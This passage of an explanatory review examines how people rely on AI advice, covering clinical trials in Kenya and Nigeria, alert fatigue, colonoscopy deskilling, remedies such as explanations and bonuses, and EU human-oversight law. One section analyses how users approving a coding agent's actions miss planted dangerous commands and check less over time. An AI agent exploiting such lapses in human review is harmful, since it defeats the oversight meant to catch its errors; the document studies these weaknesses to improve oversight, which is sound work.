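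Advice did change what officers wrote, and the panel rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as better in the AI group. But officers prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often in both groups, and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition no differently. Average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

Two other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, which few tools could achieve. They later estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions. Both studies also drew on Penda's staff of about 100 officers, so some officers in the trial's control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If those officers had learned from it, as Korom and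 colleagues' data suggest, their patients may also have benefited, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

### Better on paper

The Penda results raise the question of whether better notes mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In 660 visits, a community health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The advice therefore could not affect any patient's health, but the doctor, having examined the patient, could judge both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

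Health workers changed the prescriptions in response to the advice in 54 per cent of visits and the diagnosis in 41 per cent, and said the model had helped them give better care in 95 per cent. But the doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often, but included more tests of little use. Laboratory results showed that the advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and did not help them catch more of the patients who had these conditions.

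Much of the problem was the quality of the advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. The model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the bad advice therefore came from incomplete notes, and a better model could not fully correct for these unless it also prompted the health worker to ask the missing questions.

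Senior academic physicians also judged the plans for 59 patients from the written records. These patients were chosen because the doctor had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between versions. By the academics' judgment, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. By the judgment of the doctors who had met the patients, it fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Many of the disagreements concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic doctors may have had good reason to doubt that a particular patient would benefit from more treatment. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections could not show which group was right.

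This is a reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, where the reviewers also had only the notes. A future trial could reduce the doubt by having a second clinician re-examine a random sample of patients from both groups. This would need far fewer patients than detecting a difference in deaths.

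## How does reliance change as people get used to a tool?

Penda's clinical officers acted on more of their tool's warnings after coaching, while Virginia's judges used their risk scores less over time. Measurements from a single month would not have shown either change.

### What people learn from a tool's record

Suppose a caseworker thinks a new tool's error rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. After 20 cases without an error, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and the caseworker's estimate of the error rate has fallen from 5.5 per cent to about 2. It is then reasonable to check less. But the caseworker can only count the errors they notice. Someone who has stopped checking notices none, so their trust can keep growing without real evidence.

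A visible error is ten times as likely to come from the worse tool, so one mistake is stronger evidence against the tool than the 20 clean cases are for it. An early error can do lasting damage to trust, even though in theory it makes no difference whether the mistake comes first or last. Someone who sees the tool fail on the first day may stop using it and never see the 20 correct answers.

There is little direct evidence on timing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites research on repeated legal decisions in which trust depended on both the AI's accuracy and when it made errors. It also describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Visible errors therefore don't always cause lasting distrust.

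Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn how good an adviser is. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, and the researchers used the fifth to measure what people had learned. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. The questions were hard enough that students in a pilot got only 47 per cent right, with two answers to choose from, so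 participants could rarely tell from the advice itself whether it was right.

In these experiments, people's trust tended to start high and fell only when feedback revealed errors. Even with feedback, a chatbot with a perfect record until then could persuade people of a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. They had learned whether to trust the chatbot in general, but not how to tell when it was wrong.

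Learning when to trust a tool takes feedback on many cases of each kind, which few jobs provide. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that led to both over-reliance and under-reliance. For instance, someone might judge a tool by how often it agrees with them, and so trust it more when it shares their mistakes. Feedback alone may not be enough. In Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, which *Open Questions* also cites, whether players improved over time depended on how they chose to use the AI's feedback.

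### Too many alerts

"Alert fatigue" can mean overload, where clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones, or desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for things like vaccinations and diabetes tests, and accepted about a fifth of them.

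Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference to acceptance. This fits overload, but the analysis largely compares different clinicians, and the link with repeats could partly run the other way, because a reminder that a clinician dismisses may well appear again at the patient's next visit.

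To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders for at least six months. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline, and many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But clinicians who already dismissed four reminders in five may have grown used to reminders in general before these six were launched. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard (2012), in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

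*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and describes hospital staff who deliberately disabled alarms after too many false ones. Clinicians can also dismiss alerts for reasons other than fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, which they might have done even on their first day with the system.

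### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent that writes software can ask its user for dozens or hundreds of decisions in a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

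A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9 per cent. Users may also reject a plan simply because they want something else. And the rate leaves out requests that users no longer see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval.

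A better test of reliance is whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with people checking less after a long run of harmless requests. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the failings of human review.

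Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at a longer period. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

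These trends are compatible because refusing a step and interrupting the agent are two ways to catch the same mistake. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100. A new user, who has to approve every step, catches eight of the mistakes by refusing those steps and never interrupts. An experienced user, who lets the agent run and watches it work, catches the same eight by interrupting. The experienced user's interruption rate is 8 per cent and the new user's is zero, although both caught the same number of mistakes. If the experienced user had caught only five, their interruption rate would still be higher than the new user's, even though they missed more mistakes.

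Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them. The analysis covers people who had signed up within the previous few months, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Anthropic used its model to sort a sample of them by reason, which attributed 32 per cent to missing context or corrections and 17 per cent to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much.

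Logs like these record that a user clicked "approve", but not whether the user read the command or had good reason to think it safe. To learn whether the approvals were right, somebody would have to judge a sample of the requests independently, or plant requests whose right answer is known. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test after the agent has written it. Watching an agent and stepping in may work less well in law or medicine, where checking the result can take as much expertise as producing it.

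### Skills that fade or never form

A person can overrule a tool well only if they can still do the task themselves, and using the tool may erode that ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After that, colonoscopies were done with or without the AI depending on the date.

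The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

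The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly. The researchers had no data on inspection time. The largest fall, 12 points, was at the centre with the highest initial rate, and could partly be a return to normal after a period when the rate was high by chance.

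Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. Either the AI only partly made up for lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change, but they are too rare for this to be very informative.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The study did not measure where doctors directed their attention. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

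Two other studies found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The plausible range for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the AI, and afterwards were about as good as before. But by then they had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

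Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since they were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this. A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline, though growing experience could have masked a loss here too. The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the doctors' loss of skill, but it is a reason to look for such losses elsewhere.

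Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, but so far they have covered minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems and gave some of the participants a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent.

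Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. This removed about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71 against 77 per cent), still larger than chance would easily explain. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points.

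In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well in the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in motivation. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. People who have a chatbot solve fraction problems for them also get less practice than the others, which matters more for a trainee than for a doctor with decades of experience.

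### What a short trial can get wrong

In Poland, comparing patients examined with and without AI in the same months, as an ordinary trial would, shows a gain of 2.9 points from the AI (25.3 − 22.4). Comparing patients examined with AI to those examined before it arrived shows a loss of 3.1 points (25.3 − 28.4). If the whole fall in Poland was loss of skill, the AI's overall effect was that loss, but an ordinary trial would have shown a gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that loss of skill may explain part of the benefit that randomised trials of such tools have reported.

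Researchers can test whether a tool looks better only because the control group has lost skill by comparing hospitals that have the tool with hospitals that have never had it, where staff can't have lost skill by using it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, which compared 42 facilities with AI to 97 control facilities. AI significantly raised detection, so control groups that had lost skill are unlikely to explain all of the benefit in earlier trials.

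Because people adapt to a tool, an early measurement can also get the size of an effect wrong even when it gets the direction right. A trial of Embi and Leonard's recruitment alert that stopped after the first weeks would have found a response rate of about 50 per cent, over 40 per cent higher than the rate at the end of the 36 weeks. Early measurements can understate a benefit too, as happened in the first month at Penda.

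Running a trial for longer is not enough to show how reliance changes, because the tool may change along with its users. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because staff trusted the agent more or because it needed less help. Wang and Baiocchi's double wedge design could separate these explanations, because it compares new and long-standing users in the same period, when both can have the same version of the tool.

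## Can design, training or legal rules correct how people rely on AI?

Designers can change what users see and when they see it, employers can pay or train staff to check, and legislators can require oversight. Most tests of these remedies have been short experiments, many with online workers. Nearly all the remedies tested aim to reduce over-reliance, although the bail judges and Penda's clinical officers also made errors by rejecting good advice.

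### Explanations

To help users tell good advice from bad, an explanation has to make them more willing to accept advice that is right and less willing to accept advice that is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

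On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Both groups beat the AI alone (84 per cent) and people alone (82 per cent). Explanations produced no significant gain on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and the law questions, they tended to improve people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong. The explanations apparently made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

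Explanations also did little to help clinicians advised by a deliberately flawed model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation.

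The flawed models used misleading shortcuts. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could show that it was responding to something irrelevant, such as low bone density. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the heatmap and 9.1 points with it. Allowing for chance, the heatmap's effect could be anywhere from a gain of 7 points to a loss of nearly 3. The study therefore doesn't rule out that heatmaps help, but they are very unlikely to undo the whole loss.

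The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with a working model. AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5 per cent, and this further gain could be due to chance.

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Highlighting the route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve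 by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

Writing out the same maze route as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because following it took too much effort. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This result is impressive but very artificial, because the designers knew where the AI had gone wrong and could mark the spot. With a heatmap, the clinician still has to work out whether the highlighted area matters. Designers may get closer to the maze result where software can point to something easy to check, such as the line in a patient's record that lists an allergy.

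### Making people think before they see the advice

Another remedy is to interrupt the user's habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this. Some participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to give their own answer first. The 199 online workers in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of cases.

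| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first clearly helped when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Judging by the figures, those who had to think first did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67 per cent against 72). That difference may be chance, but it would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. With this approach, an organisation whose software was right more than three quarters of the time could become less accurate overall.

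Participants in this experiment rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs less and were less willing to use them, but both differences could be due to chance, although researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that users dislike being made to think. In general, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design is safest.

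The three forced designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for the person's own judgment first. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of the re-arrest experiment found mixed results for answering first. In real work, the Douglas County teams discussed each report before looking at the score, and then mostly explained away scores they disagreed with. Answering first may suit a job where people accept too much of the AI's advice, but it could make things worse where they already ignore good advice.

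### Paying people to check

Someone can over-rely on software simply because checking is not worth their effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person who cares only about their own reward will accept the advice when

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

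Suppose a caseworker gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, and working through the file takes effort worth 2 points. The effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. A caseworker who would be right 84 per cent of the time after working through the file will therefore accept advice that is right only 75 per cent of the time. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI, equal to the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. For this caseworker it would be about 2.4 points.

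They tested the idea on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each image, workers could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group received standard pay, another got a bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves, and a third got a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI was unsure.

| | Standard pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
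|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses greatly reduced reliance but did not clearly improve decisions. Holstein and colleagues report the 1-point gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus as statistically significant. But the gain is 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small would not be significant in an ordinary test. The significance seems to come from how they weighted the data. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave about 15 right answers in the five minutes, compared with about 16 under standard pay.

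The last row of the table suggests that many people gamed the scheme by choosing to solve an image and then copying the AI. Some may have reached the same answer on their own, but several admitted copying the AI for the bonus. The targeted bonus also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on images where it was better than they were.

Higher stakes may work better than a bonus for independence. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. But most judges and nurses are salaried, and to pay a bonus per correct case, someone has to know the right answer. The formula also treats effort as a burden on the worker alone, but an employer may prefer that a nurse accept fairly good advice and use the time saved for another patient.

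### Warnings and training

A simple remedy is to warn people that the system makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those warned about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly than those given only general instructions. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. People who checked more also chose better applicants, but this was a correlation, and careful people may do both.

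A warning is not enough by itself, since the students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation were warned and still followed most of the false prompts. Planted errors also misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A proper test of training would train a random half of the doctors and give both halves the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The test should include right advice because training that only teaches suspicion could reduce over-reliance and still make diagnoses worse.

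The most encouraging evidence from real work is the improvement at Penda after officers received coaching on the specific tool they used, though the coaching may have caused only part of it.

### Showing advice only where it is likely to help

If people combine AI advice badly with their own judgment, an organisation can sometimes divide the cases between people and the AI instead. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares ways of dividing chest X-rays between physicians and an AI that looks for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The AI was more accurate on easier images, and physicians were more accurate on difficult ones. When the AI read every image first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians, the results were better than either achieved alone. Agarwal and colleagues use similar reasoning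 in their proposal for radiologists.

This strategy depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. A model that has learned to diagnose pneumonia in every 80-year-old may be wrong with high confidence, and the strategy would then remove the physician from the cases that most need one. Hiding uncertain advice while leaving every decision to the physician avoids that danger, but physicians may take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong.

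The study evaluated possible strategies but did not put any into use. The closest test in real care is the MASAI breast-screening trial, but it combined sorting by risk with marks on the images, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing up the work.

### What European law requires

Legislators have mostly relied on the person who makes the final decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that passively approving a computer's answer does not satisfy this rule.

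Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. These overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the law calls automation bias. The article also covers the power to override or stop the system.

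None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 14, which is in section 2. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

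Awareness is a weak requirement because a provider can satisfy much of the rule with a warning, and the experiments suggest that a warning encourages checking but leaves many errors uncaught. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company cannot give a caseworker more time per file. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, so an official who habitually rejects good advice could still comply with it.

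It is also hard to tell whether anyone has complied with a duty of effective human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit such a duty, and that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but vaguer rules. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists but cannot see whether an official is aware of a bias. Regulators could learn more by testing performance. For example, they could add some wrong recommendations to a set of old cases, then count how many the staff caught and how much correct advice they rejected.

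### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Green argued that requiring oversight therefore gives false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool by promising that a human will decide, then blame that human when the tool fails. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and approve the plan.

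One practitioner has the same worry, complaining in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. Jabbour and colleagues similarly concluded that clinicians may not be a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Green's claim about human ability is too general for the evidence from real work. Allegheny County's screeners resisted scores that a fault had made wrong, the Dane County judge imposed less needless bail than the algorithm would have, and a child-protection trial in Colorado found fewer injuries when workers had a score they were free to ignore. But these examples don't justify a law that assumes oversight works everywhere, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. These mixed results fit Green's proposal rather well,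 because an agency like Allegheny's could produce evidence for its form of oversight and the bail court could not.

The claim that oversight duties lead agencies to adopt worse tools is harder to assess because experiments on reliance cannot test it. Researchers would have to compare what similar agencies buy with and without such a duty. An agency without the duty might buy the same tool and use it to automate the decision.

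A human veto can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a named official to give reasons, hear an objection and have the power to change the result. A court or a minister can question that official afterwards. On this view, a society might accept a few more errors so that people can challenge decisions, much as it accepts the cost of appeals.

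This argument justifies less human review than many oversight rules require. It supports having a person with the time and authority to reconsider a decision when somebody contests it, but not having a caseworker click "approve" hundreds of times a day. Reconsidering on request may also be more accurate than routine checking, because applicants who object often bring facts the software didn't have. However, people who don't know software was involved, or can't afford help, are less likely to object. An agency that relies on appeals therefore needs to check some of the decisions nobody challenges.

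### What to monitor after launch

An organisation can start with its override records, but it has to audit accepted recommendations too. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year and its staff override 500 recommendations. Auditors check 100 overrides at random and find 40 right, then check 200 accepted recommendations and find 20 wrong. Scaled up to the whole year:

- Staff made about 200 right overrides and 300 wrong ones, so overriding cost about 100 right decisions.
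- Staff accepted about 950 wrong recommendations, although with a sample of 200 the true number could be anywhere from about 550 to 1,350.

Far more errors are among the accepted recommendations than among the overrides. An audit of overrides alone would miss them and would suggest that staff should defer more. The next step would be to find out what the wrongly accepted cases have in common and whether staff could have recognised the errors. The office should also count refusals and grants separately.

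The auditors should judge each case without seeing the recommendation, or they may share the bias they are looking for. They may also disagree with each other. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which reviewers of hospital records agreed on when sepsis began in only 36 per cent of cases. Having two auditors judge some of the same cases would show how far to trust the results.

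Differences between users are useful but easy to over-interpret. If auditors check 25 overrides from each of two caseworkers and find that one was right 10 times and the other 14 times, chance could easily produce that gap of 16 percentage points. The caseworkers may also handle different kinds of cases. It is safer to look for a gap that persists from year to year, or to compare whole teams that receive similar cases. The office can then ask what the better team does differently.

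If managers set a target for any of these numbers, staff may change their records instead of their decisions. Some Polish caseworkers changed the answers used to calculate a score, so the office should also log changes to the software's inputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem with a US measure of sepsis care, whose strict rules can shift hospitals' attention from the patient to documentation.

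The software's accuracy can also drift as the cases change, and staff can lose skill. To detect either, the office could hide the advice in a random 5 per cent of cases, where a mistake would do little harm or a second person could check the decision. Each year, auditing those 500 cases and 500 similar ones with advice would measure the advice's effect on accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. If accuracy without advice fell from year to year while the cases stayed much the same, the office would have reason to suspect that staff were losing skill.
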